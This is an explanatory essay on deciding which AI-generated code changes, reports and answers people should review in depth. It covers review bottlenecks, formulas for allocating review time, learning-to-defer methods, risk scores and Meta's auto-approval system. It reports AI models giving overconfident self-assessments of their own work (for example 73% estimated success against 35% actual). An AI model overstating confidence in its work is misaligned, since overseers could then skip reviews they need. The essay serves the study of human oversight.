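# Deciding which AI outputs people should review in depth

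## Why not everything can be read

AI systems now write code, documents and mathematical proofs, and propose actions such as sending a payment. People have to decide whether to rely on this work, but checking it takes human time, and the supply of that time grows slowly. An organisation that uses AI heavily must therefore choose which outputs to read carefully, which to glance at and which to leave unread. This choice is called triage, a term from emergency medicine, where staff who cannot treat every patient at once sort them by urgency.

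An output is one reviewable unit of AI work, such as a code change, a report, a proof or a proposed action. A fault is a defect that would cause harm or loss if someone accepted the output. The review budget is the human time available for review in a period. If eight people each set aside five hours a week for review, their budget is forty hours a week.

### One change at four depths

Suppose an online shop has a bug that refunds customers twice if they click the refund button twice. An AI coding agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, writes a 120-line fix. It submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed code change that needs approval before it joins the main program (some companies call this a "diff"). Before paying a refund, the new code checks whether the shop has already refunded that order, and stops if so. But customers sometimes return two items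 from one order a week apart, and the new code would wrongly block the second refund.

Review depth is how thoroughly someone checks an output. At the shallowest depth, nobody looks at it. The shop's automated tests run, including one the agent wrote for the double click. They pass because none of them covers two returns from one order, and the change goes live.

A skim takes a couple of minutes. The reviewer reads the description and sees which files changed. They would notice if a refund fix had also altered the login page, but the faulty line looks reasonable at that speed.

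A full reading takes perhaps half an hour. The reviewer follows every line and finds that the lookup compares order numbers. This will concern them only if they know that the shop refunds single items, which the 120 lines don't mention.

Independent reproduction might take half a day. The reviewer starts from the original complaint rather than the agent's work, writes a separate fix, runs both versions on last month's real refunds, and compares the results. The second returns show up as mismatches, even if the reviewer would never have thought of them.

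People can review other outputs at the same four depths. A reader can ignore a financial report, skim it, read it in full, or recalculate its figures from the raw accounts. Given the timings above, forty hours is enough for about 1,200 skims, 80 full readings or 10 reproductions.

### More code, longer queues

The most detailed evidence that production has outpaced review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper uses records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. The records combine personnel data, code repositories, task trackers, calendars and logs of AI use, so the economists can follow work from the first lines of code to the finished feature. According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November 2026 version follows 655 firms,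 with 720,542 engineers between them, over the period between January 2021 and August 2026. It contains about 445 million recorded pieces of activity.

Firms adopted AI tools at different dates, so Chen and Stratton compare the change at a firm after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted, a method called staggered difference-in-differences. If pull requests rose by 40 per engineer at the adopters and by 10 elsewhere, the estimated effect of the tools would be 30 per engineer. The method works only if early adopters, late adopters and non-adopters would have followed similar trends without the tools. Chen and Stratton defend this assumption by pointing out that procurement, which includes security checks, legal approval and pilots, takes far longer at some firms than at others, for reasons that plausibly have little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

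Lines of code rose 44% and pull requests rose 35.7% after firms adopted coding agents, according to Woodruff's account of the November results. Resolved issues, the entries in a task tracker that close once the work is in use, rose 13.7%, an estimate of borderline statistical significance. Review comes between the pull request and the resolved issue, and the time from submitting a pull request to its approval grew by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review took 58.5% longer once it had begun.

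If a team that used to receive and review 50 pull requests a week starts receiving 68, its review queue grows by 18 a week until the team reviews more, reviews less deeply or accepts fewer. The firms in Chen and Stratton's study mostly chose to review more. Labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7%, and labour spent on review rose by an estimated 43.4%. In their August version, Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment, so the extra reviewing probably came out of existing engineers' time.

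Woodruff had argued that most teams under this pressure end up approving changes with little real review, but withdrew the claim days later after seeing that comments per change had risen 38.6% and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. Woodruff concludes that the typical firm reviews more closely, though that may be too generous. If the labour and pull-request figures are measured on the same basis, reviewing time per pull request rose by only about 6%, which suggests that much of the added delay was waiting and back-and-forth.

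Firms cannot easily clear the queue by adopting AI review tools or hiring engineers. Although 79.1% of firms had adopted such tools, people still did most of the reviewing. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code. A reviewer with that sort of knowledge would have caught the refund fault, but a newly hired engineer does not have it.

The study is limited to firms that pay for engineering analytics, which may be better organised than most. Bug reports are a loose proxy for damage, and as Woodruff notes, the data contain no record of outages. Because Chen and Stratton date adoption by firm, their averages include engineers who barely used the tools, which lowers the estimates. The figures also changed between versions, though their direction did not, so the exact sizes deserve less trust. In August, with 718 firms and data to March 2026, Chen and Stratton put the rise in pull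 requests at 23% and ruled out a rise in finished output above 12%; the November estimate of 13.7% is just outside that bound. Review times rose 49% in the August version, according to the French report *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*.

Chen and Stratton also simulate software output to 2031. It rises 57.8% and then levels off if review keeps its present pace, but rises 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding does. These projections give a sense of how much a firm might think it gains by reviewing less.

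A separate study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a similar pattern among developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The sample had more than 100,000 people, according to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Autocomplete tools and agents that work alongside the developer together raised coding activity by 140%, while releases of finished software rose by 30%.

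Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how readily one input can replace another: at zero the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. In the standard formula, with the two inputs weighted equally for illustration, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Set both to 1 and Y is 1. Doubling A raises Y by 21%. Raising A without limit lifts Y by 26% in total and no further, as long as H stays where it is. Human effort here includes testing and launching software as well as reviewing it, so the estimate describes human steps in general.

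Engineers' own accounts fit these measurements. Vella and Blincoe (2026) questioned professional software engineers twice, six months apart, and found that their focus had shifted from creating to verifying; 82% reported spending less time writing code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. A company that sells AI code review sponsored that survey, so it is weaker evidence than the activity records. The pressure affects both companies and open-source projects. Code volume has grown at Meta, and Apache DataFusion, an open-source query engine, has a review backlog.

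### Twice the papers, three times the reviewers

Scientific conferences face a similar problem. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main AI conferences, received nearly 29,000 submissions to the main track of its 2026 meeting. After the organisers removed papers that broke the submission rules, roughly 23,000 remained for review, nearly twice as many as reviewers had handled the year before.

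Nobody knows how much of that growth comes from AI tools, because submission counts don't record how papers were written. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, calls the surge "coincident" with advances in language models and notes that submissions to journals and conferences have been climbing since the 1990s. AI is also the conference's subject, and a booming subject attracts researchers whether or not they write with AI tools. Location may have mattered too. AAAI-26 met in Singapore, its first time outside North America, and about 20,000 of the submissions came from China. However, the program chairs, Jenkins and Taylor (2026), recall in *We Survived! Program Chair Reflections from Running a Massive AAAI-26 Conference* that they had worried the move would reduce submissions. AI tools make drafting faster and probably account for some of the doubling, but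 estimating their share would require comparing authors who use the tools with similar authors who don't, as Chen and Stratton did for firms.

Review did keep up at AAAI-26. The organisers expanded the program committee to more than 28,000 people, nearly three times its previous size, so the number of papers per member fell by about a third. Jenkins and Taylor report that every paper received at least two human reviews, and those reaching the second phase at least three. Most of this work is unpaid, and Verma points out that already overburdened early-career researchers do much of it. A software firm whose reviewers need to know a particular piece of code doesn't have a large community to recruit from, as a conference does.

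### Two errors and three criteria

Once a team stops reading everything to the same depth, it can leave a faulty output unread or spend time on a sound one. The unread fault may surface weeks later as a loss, or never be discovered. Reviewing the sound output immediately takes up hours that could have gone to a faulty one.

When a team can read only a fixed number of outputs in full, better selection reduces both errors, missing faulty outputs and reading sound ones. Suppose 5 of 100 outputs are faulty and the team can read 20. A team that picks at random will on average read 1 faulty output and 19 sound ones, and miss 4 faults. A team that could pick perfectly would read all 5 faulty outputs and 15 sound ones. The two errors trade off against each other only when the number of readings changes. With 40 random readings, the team would on average miss 3 faults instead of 4, but read 38 sound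 outputs instead of 19.

People can use three criteria to choose which outputs to review in depth. Fault probability is the estimated chance that an output contains a fault. Stakes are the size of the loss if a fault gets through, after allowing for how much of it people can undo. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss. Novelty is how much an output differs from those already reviewed, which limits what people can infer about it from past results.

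The criteria can disagree. Imagine that a team has time to read one of three changes, with these invented figures:

| Change | Fault probability | Stakes | Expected loss | Novelty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite of an internal sales chart | 30% | $500 | $150 | Low |
| One-line edit to the rule for deleting old customer records | 1% | $200,000 | $2,000 | Low |
| First AI-written change to a warehouse robot's controls | 5%, a guess | $20,000 | $1,000 | High |

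The sales chart would be read first if outputs were ranked by probability of fault, although a fault there would cause only brief embarrassment. The deletion rule would come first if they were ranked by stakes, because nobody can restore the records, and the robot would come first if they were ranked by novelty. The deletion rule also has the highest expected loss, but the robot's 5% fault probability isn't based on any track record. If the true figure were 20%, the robot's expected loss would be $4,000 and it would rank first.

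### Three ways to respond

The first option is to read everything and accept the delay. The best argument for it is that nobody has to predict where the faults are, and people stay familiar with the systems they are responsible for. The firms in Chen and Stratton's data tended towards this approach, and their bug reports did not rise.

A team can also read nothing and rely on automated checks. These take minutes, apply the same standard to every output, and scale with the volume of outputs. When people can state exactly what counts as correct, as with a mathematical proof in a formal language, an automated check is more reliable than a human reading. When a mistake is easy to reverse, fixing it afterwards may take less work than looking for it beforehand.

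The remaining option is to read selectively. Faults and losses are unevenly spread across outputs, so moving an hour of review from the sales chart to the deletion rule prevents more loss. That advantage depends on how well the team can estimate, before anyone reads an output, how much loss reading it would prevent.

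## How to divide a fixed amount of review time

Reading an output prevents only part of its expected loss, because a reviewer can look at a fault and miss it. A team dividing its review time therefore also needs to estimate how quickly a reviewer would find faults in each output.

The mathematics for dividing review time comes from the theory of optimal search. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory's origin to a US Navy research group during the Second World War. Searchers had to look for submarines with limited effort and only a rough idea of where they might be. A review team also has limited time and only a rough idea of which outputs contain problems.

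Suppose an output does contain a fault. The chance that t hours of review find it is

1 − exp(−kt)

where k measures how fast review works on that output. At k = 1, one hour finds the fault 63% of the time and two hours find it 86% of the time. At k = 4, one hour is enough 98% of the time. Each further hour catches the same fraction of what earlier hours missed, so the gain shrinks as reading goes on. This curve, with a separate k for each location, is among the most common in search theory, as *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) notes.

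If an output has fault probability p and stakes L, reviewing it for t hours averts an average loss of pL(1 − exp(−kt)). The team wants to maximize the total loss averted across all outputs without exceeding its review budget.

After t hours on an output, further reading averts loss at a rate of pLk exp(−kt) dollars an hour, which is the slope of the curve. If that rate is $3,000 on one output and $1,000 on another, moving a minute to the $3,000 output averts about $33 more. Such moves stop paying once every output that gets any time has the same rate. Call that common rate m. Setting pLk exp(−kt) equal to m and solving for t gives

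t = (1/k) ln(pLk / m)

If an output's pLk is below m, even its first minute of review is worth less than a minute spent elsewhere, so it gets no time. To find m, the team starts with a high value and lowers it until the assigned hours add up to the budget.

The number m is the value of one more hour of review, which economists call a shadow price. It rises when outputs pile up and falls when reviewers have time to spare.

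### Two hours, four changes

Suppose the online shop has two hours to review four changes, with these invented figures:

| Change | p | L | k | pL | pLk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: card payment code | 0.02 | $500,000 | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| B: weekly marketing email | 0.20 | $2,000 | 4 | $400 | $1,600 |
| C: stock ordering rule | 0.05 | $40,000 | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| D: layout of an internal page | 0.30 | $100 | 4 | $30 | $120 |

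Try giving time only to A and C, which have the highest pLk. Their hours must add up to two:

ln(10,000/m) + ½ ln(4,000/m) = 2

This gives m ≈ $1,942. B and D have a pLk below this value, so leaving them out was right. A gets ln(10,000/1,942), or about 1.64 hours, and C gets the remaining 0.36 hours.

| Split | A | B | C | D | Loss averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | 1.64 h | 0 | 0.36 h | 0 | $9,090 |
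| Equal shares | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | 0.5 h | $5,570 |
| The two likeliest to be faulty | 0 | 1 h | 0 | 1 h | $420 |

The best split may be hard to defend in practice, because it gives 82% of the time to A, the least likely of the four to be faulty. If the team faced the same choice a hundred times, reviewers would find about four faults with the best split and about 49 if they spent the hours on B and D instead. A manager who judges reviewers by the number of faults they find would push them towards B and D, even though that plan prevents only a twentieth as much loss.

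At the end of the two hours, another minute of review would avert about $32 in losses, so m is about $1,900 an hour. A full third hour would avert less, about $1,450, because the gains keep shrinking. The plan includes B once the budget passes 2.3 hours, and D only at 6.8 hours. The shop can also use m to decide how much review to buy. If a reviewer costs $150 an hour, it should keep adding hours until m falls to $150, at about 6.4 hours, when D is still unread.

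The same calculation gives an order of work. The reviewer spends the first 55 minutes on A alone, then divides the remaining time between A and C. *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (Hong, 2022) notes that a plan of this kind remains the best use of the time spent even if someone cuts the budget halfway through.

### What a person adds to the machine

Reviewing an output can be a poor use of time even when its expected loss is large. Suppose the shop's reviewers know so little about card payments that an hour would catch only 1% of the faults in A. Then k is about 0.01 and pLk falls to $100, so A gets no time, C gets 1.49 hours and B gets 0.51. A is still the most dangerous change, but these reviewers can do almost nothing about it, so the shop needs a different kind of check or a reviewer who knows the code.

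In rejection learning, which dates back to work by Chow in 1970, a program hands a case to a person when its own confidence is too low. Madras and colleagues objected in 2018 that this ignores how well the person will do. They proposed learning to defer, in which the system also learns from records of human errors and hands over the cases where a person is more likely to be right.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, added a budget of human effort. Total loss is the machine's errors on the cases it handles plus people's errors on the rest, and people's errors depend on how much effort each case gets. They rank cases by expected human error minus expected machine error, and automate those with the highest values.

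One study tested dividing work between doctors and an algorithm on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade for eye disease caused by diabetes. The error rate was about 5.5% when doctors graded every image, 4% when the algorithm did, and about 3.5% when the images were divided between them. The algorithm was better on average, but doctors were less likely to err on around 5% of the images. Automating the easy images also freed doctors' time, so that several could grade a hard one.

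Raghu and colleagues also tried sorting images only by the algorithm's uncertainty. This did better than either the doctors or the algorithm alone, but not as well as sorting by the predicted difference in error between them. Uncertainty is a reasonable guide when people are good at the cases where the machine is uncertain. It fails when a case is hard for everyone, and when the machine has low uncertainty but makes a mistake a person would spot at once. It is better to estimate how much a person would improve on the machine. Raghu and colleagues' estimates of this were far from perfect, since sorting by the true difference, which nobody would know in practice, did much better.

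In *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (2021), Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez proved a general form of the rule. When people can take only a fixed share of cases, the best policy sends a case to a person if the machine's expected loss exceeds the person's by more than some threshold. Suppose the machine's expected loss is $900 on one case and $1,000 on another, and a person's is $200 and $950. A person with time for only one should take the first, because that saves $700 rather than $50. The threshold works like m, but is measured per case instead of per hour. It never falls below zero, so a case on which the person would do worse stays with the machine even when reviewers are idle.

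### When the best reviewer is busy

So far we have assumed that review hours are interchangeable. But reviewers on a real team have different knowledge and separate schedules. A rule that sends each output to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly may send everything to one person.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have time to review one change, and the two changes are to database code and a web page. Ana catches 90% of faults in both kinds of work. Ben catches 80% in database code and 40% in web pages. If the two changes have the same expected loss, Ana should review the web page, even though she is also better than Ben at reviewing database code. This catches 85% of the faults on average, compared with 65% if they swap.

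*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes such assignments for whole batches of cases. One model estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case, and a solver then finds the assignment with the lowest expected penalty for errors within everyone's workload limit. False alarms and missed faults can carry different penalties. The system needs only one expert's decision on each past case, whereas many earlier methods needed every expert's decision on every case, which few organisations have on record.

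In tests on detecting fraudulent bank account applications, the system lowered the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The tests used nine simulated fraud analysts whose mistakes followed a formula. Real reviewers get tired, change jobs and learn, so the reduction could be quite different in a working team.

Alves and colleagues also disagree with some earlier researchers about how to train the model. Okati and colleagues show that a model trained to handle every case is generally not the best one to pair with people, because part of its training goes towards cases that people will handle. Alves and colleagues reply that a model trained only for its own share of cases will do badly when reviewers are away and it has to handle their cases too. That seems a good reason for a team whose review hours vary from week to week to accept a slightly less specialised model.

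More methods with workload limits followed, including those by Nguyen and colleagues and by DeSalvo and colleagues in 2025. Most learn from a fixed set of past records, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026). That paper proposes a method that learns what each agent is good at as work comes in, while keeping within each agent's long-run limit.

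### Reading that would change the decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) defines the value of consulting a person as the expected loss from keeping the machine's decision after learning what the person found. If no finding could change the decision, the value is zero, even when the reviewer knows something the machine doesn't.

Suppose a model puts the chance of an illness at 60%, and a radiologist's reading might lower it to 30%. If a missed illness and a false alarm are equally harmful, the hospital should treat when the chance is above 50%, so the reading could change the decision. If a missed illness is five times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 17%. The hospital should then treat the patient at either 60% or 30%, so the radiologist's time would do more good on another case.

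Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays with five radiologists. When all errors counted equally and there was time to review a fifth of the cases, choosing by this measure raised accuracy by 16.4 percentage points. Choosing the cases where the model was most uncertain raised it by 14.4 points, and choosing at random by 7.6. When missed illnesses counted five times as much, the new measure barely beat a simpler one, the distance between the model's probability and the point where the decision would flip. Teams without good records of their reviewers can probably get most of the benefit from the simpler measure.

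When false alarms were weighted five times as heavily, no method gained much. An estimated 97% of the cases where the model and radiologist disagreed most had no review value. So disagreement between a person and an AI model is, by itself, a poor reason to send more cases for review. Jarmak (2026) gives similar advice for software in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, under the heading "Allocate review where it can change the outcome". If a team must release a change tonight whatever the reviewer finds, reviewing it tomorrow morning may do more good.

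Finding a fault is also less useful if nobody can repair it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) score each AI answer by multiplying its risk of being wrong by how readily someone could fix it and by its impact, then dividing by the effort of reviewing it. They tested this on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews. Ranking by risk alone caught nearly as many wrong answers as ranking by the full score, but reviewers could repair only about 43 of the answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by the full score.

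Achieving that improvement meant leaving more of the severe errors in place. In one run, using the full score left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unread, because such answers are hard to fix. Park and colleagues planted the errors themselves and set the fixability scores by type of error, which favours their method. Their measure also doesn't count withholding a bad answer as a benefit. A software team can reject a faulty change and ask the agent to try again, so it should give fixability less weight.

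A team can apply the same reasoning within a single output. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, split the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and had AI models score all ten. They asked which human judgements would most improve a prediction of the paper's overall review score. A large gap between AI and human scores was a poor guide, because a program can correct a consistent error. For example, if the AI always scores papers one point too high, the program can subtract a point. People are most useful on aspects where human judgement varies from paper to paper in ways the AI's scores don't match, and where that variation affects the overall score.

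Across up to 3,408 conference submissions, human judgements on three well-chosen aspects predicted the overall score almost as well as judgements on all ten. A language model extracted these judgements from existing reviews, whose writers had presumably read the whole paper, so judging only three aspects may take more than three-tenths of the time.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that each minute spent reading an output averts a little loss, independently of the time spent on other outputs. But a reviewer must often learn the background before finding anything. If C needed more than about 13 minutes of preparation and A needed none, the shop should drop C and spend both hours on A. More time also may not help a reviewer who lacks the background to spot a fault, as with the refund fix. The curve then flattens well below 100%, and independent reproduction would be better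 than another hour of reading.

Faults also come in groups, because an agent may repeat one misunderstanding in many places. Suppose ten changes rely on the same new function, which has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a fault would cost $5,000 in each change. Each change has an expected loss of $100 on its own. But one careful reading of the function protects all ten, so the function should count as a single output with an expected loss of $1,000. After that reading, the changes themselves are worth much less review time. If the reader finds a fault, the team should raise p for everything else the agent produced on the same assumption and recalculate the split.

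Review also teaches people things, which the formula doesn't count. Reviewers get to know the code, which raises k for later changes. The person in charge of the agent can add a lesson to its instructions, which lowers p. The team also learns how often each kind of output is faulty. Under the best split, nobody reads B or D, so the shop never finds out whether 20% and 30% were good estimates.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for sending AI answers to experts. The system sends an answer when the expected harm from an error outweighs the burden of one more review, including the delay to others in the queue. It estimates the AI's accuracy only from answers that experts have checked. A few lucky successes could therefore lead it to stop sending a type of answer for review, leaving no new results to correct the overestimate. To prevent this,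 the rule uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the results so far.

Their rule is very cautious at first. In a run of 1,000 questions, if every reviewed answer were correct, their formula would put the assumed accuracy at about 5% after three reviews and about 92% after a hundred. The method also assumes that experts are always right, but the doctors in Raghu and colleagues' work were not. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) addresses a related problem in which a firm must divide human checking among many tasks without knowing beforehand where its AI is reliable. Human judgements also vary in that problem, so the firm needs several for each task.

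The most serious weakness is that p and L are guesses. Suppose the true fault probability of A is 2%, but the shop's estimate is ten times too high or too low:

| Estimated p for A | A | B | C | D | Loss actually averted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.00 h | 0 | 0 | 0 | $8,650 |
| 2% (correct) | 1.64 h | 0 | 0.36 h | 0 | $9,090 |
| 0.2% | 0.68 h | 0.29 h | 1.03 h | 0 | $6,950 |

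The overestimate costs the shop about $440 and the underestimate about $2,130. Spending too much time on A does little harm here because little is at stake in the other changes. A tenfold error in L would affect the split in the same way because the formula uses only the product of p and L. For a given m, multiplying p by ten adds ln(10)/k hours to an output's review time, which is 2.3 hours for A and 35 minutes for B. Errors in p therefore change review time most for outputs that are slow to review.

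Now suppose the shop estimates 2% and the true figure is 0.2%. The split that looks best on that estimate averts about $1,830, while equal shares would have averted about $2,030. Hong finds that in search theory, too, a plan that is optimal under the searcher's own probabilities can do worse than another plan throughout the search. The problem fades in a long search because the searcher eventually looks everywhere. A review team short of hours can't do that, so better estimates can be worth more than extra reading. Correcting the tenfold underestimate of A would avert another $2,130, compared with $1,450 from adding a third hour to a plan that was already correct.

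## Estimating how likely an output is to be faulty

The online shop's most costly mistake was underestimating p, the probability that its card payment change was faulty. A team cannot measure p directly for an output nobody has read, but it can use how often similar outputs were faulty to calculate a risk score, a number for ranking outputs by how likely they are to cause harm.

A useful score ranks faulty outputs above sound ones, which statisticians call discrimination. It may also give accurate probabilities, so that about 10% of the outputs scored at 10% are faulty, which is called calibration. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that a team needs only discrimination if it just wants to accept every output that scores below a cut-off. The formula for dividing review hours also needs calibration, because it multiplies p, the probability that an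 output is faulty, by the stakes.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty output gets a riskier score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### What goes into a risk score

Meta's Diff Risk Score is the best documented example. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, which Meta built to relax its code freezes. These were periods, such as Black Friday, when it held back changes to avoid outages. Meta had previously asked experts to list risky parts of the code and blocked every change there, including edits to comments, which can't break anything. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a similar move from freezes to risk scores at an unnamed technology company.

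The engineers calculated almost 100 possible predictors and kept about a dozen, partly because developers would understand them:

| Kind of evidence | What the model used |
| --- | --- |
| Size | Lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file; whether the change creates new files |
| Spread | Number of files changed; number of people who have edited them |
| Place | Earlier incidents in the same file or folder; whether a critical service uses the code; its complexity and programming language |
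| Author | Whether the author created the file; how many changes they have made before |

The model was a logistic regression, in which each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of an incident. Suppose an ordinary change has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident. If an earlier incident in the same file triples the odds and being in a critical service doubles them, a change with both has about a 1 in 100 chance.

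Abreu and colleagues tested the score on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused severe incidents. They also fine-tuned a language model on past incidents and gave it only the title, test plan and code of each change.

| Share of changes flagged | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by the fine-tuned language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
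| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Reading the code clearly helped, but only after training on incidents. A larger language model without that training caught 18.0% of incidents at the 10% level, fewer than the regression. Even with the best model, only about one in 140 changes flagged at the 10% level led to an incident (129 of about 18,100).

Any such model needs a record of which past changes caused harm, and compiling that record takes work. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes how engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, started from 377 incident reports, used an AI model to extract the changes responsible, and had experts check the links from 2024. About 5% of changes to the live service led to a reported incident, roughly thirty times the rate in Meta's test data. The two companies probably differ in what they count as an incident and how much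 they put into one change, so a team can't use another company's probabilities. A small company may have too few incidents to train on, but it can use the faults its reviewers find, which are far more common.

Incident records are also biased because people had normally reviewed the changes before they went live. If reviewers catch nearly every fault in payment code, payment code will cause few incidents, and a model trained on incidents will rate it as safe. The model's score then estimates the risk that remains after human review. If a team uses that score to decide where to drop human review, the faults that reviewers used to catch could go live.

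Test results can update the estimate for a particular output. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of change are faulty, and the tests catch 70% of the faults and never fail a sound change. Among changes that pass, the faulty share falls to about 3%. If the tests catch only 10% of the faults, it falls to about 9%, so a pass barely changes the estimate. Tests that an agent writes for its own work may be closer to the second case, since they can reflect the same misunderstanding as the work, as happened with the shop's refund fix.

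### Asking the model how sure it is

A team can also ask an AI model how likely a piece of work is to be right. This needs no incident history, so it is attractive for new kinds of work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 100 difficult programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks. After each attempt, an agent running the same model inspected the finished change and estimated the chance that it worked.

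| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The overconfidence is the easier problem to fix. If a model estimates a 73% chance of success but succeeds 35% of the time, a team can learn to lower its estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical correction cut the average gap between estimated and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1.

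The AUCs are more worrying, because all three are close to chance. This kind of correction lowers high estimates without changing their order. If it gives every change an estimate of about 35%, the estimates may be calibrated, but they don't help anyone choose what to read. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026) found the same difference between calibration and ranking among agents that took turns answering questions. In the main test, the agents reported 79% confidence on average and were right 52% of the time, with an AUC of 0.72. Recalibration almost removed the gap between confidence and accuracy. But in two tests with Google's Gemma models, the raw confidence had AUCs of 0.54 and 0.44, which recalibration could not have fixed.

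The wording of the request can affect the estimate. Kaddour and colleagues also told the inspecting agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. In one task, an agent had added a single line to make a library website show an extra identifier. With the ordinary instructions, the inspecting agent gave the change an 85% chance of working. When told to look for bugs, it found that a later step would still drop the identifier, and gave the change a 25% chance. The change did fail. Across all the tasks, the instruction to look for bugs raised the AUC for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0.55 to 0.64. It didn't improve the AUC for GPT-5.2-Codex, and only lowered all that model's estimates by about the same amount. It also raised the cost from 23 to 52 cents a change.

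Surprisingly, estimates made before any code was written ranked the tasks slightly better than ordinary inspections of the finished work. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change leads the model to give too little weight to how hard the task was. The difference could be due to chance, since there were only 100 tasks, but it went the same way for all three models.

Those models are now several releases old, but a newer one has a similar problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered research questions with about 98% stated confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When the relevant evidence was buried, it gave 118 answers with confidence of 90% or more, and about 22 of them were wrong. It gave five answers with confidence between 60% and 89%, and four of those were wrong. Reviewing only those five would be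 efficient, but it would miss the other 22 or so errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 did better, with confidence that was close to its accuracy on the ordinary questions and slightly too high when the evidence was buried.

Models differ a lot in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured average gaps from 7 percentage points for GPT-5 to 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human tester had a smaller gap than any model. The size of the gap also depends on the kind of work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of GPT-5.6 Sol pick 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. The model was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to settle.

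A team with access to a model's internals can look at the probability the model gave each word or symbol as it wrote, instead of asking it how confident it is. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 measures taken during or after writing on four small open models, and none had an AUC above 0.70. In one pair of programs, the correct one compared every pair of items in a list and the faulty one compared only neighbours, yet the model's confidence was about the same for both. A program can do the wrong job even when each of its lines is a likely one. These measures may work better on larger models, but a team would need to check that on its own work.

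I would therefore treat a model's low confidence as a good reason to have a person review an output, but I would not rely on high confidence to skip the review.

### RADAR, step by step

Meta combines most of these signals in RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, which approves some code changes with no human review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe the pressure behind it. In a year, lines of code per human-landed change rose 105.9% and changes per developer rose 51%, with AI agents responsible for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell. ("Landing" a change means merging it into the main code.)

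RADAR first separates changes written by humans from those made by automated sources, which it divides into three groups. The first is fixed scripts that make the same mechanical edit in many places. Engineers approve each script once, and its changes then skip the AI review. The second is scripts that use a language model. Their edits can vary, so RADAR checks every change. The third is "runbooks", standing instructions that tell an AI agent how to do one kind of job, such as deleting unused code.

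RADAR then applies eligibility rules. It sends a change to a person if the change touches open-source code, code covered by US financial reporting law, or anything that requires an extra review. Human authors must have a suitable role and belong to a team that handles its own emergencies. Over the past 60 days, each runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts (changes that engineers later undid), few rejections by human reviewers, and some minimum number of landed changes. Meta also caps how many changes a runbook can land in a day and permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents.

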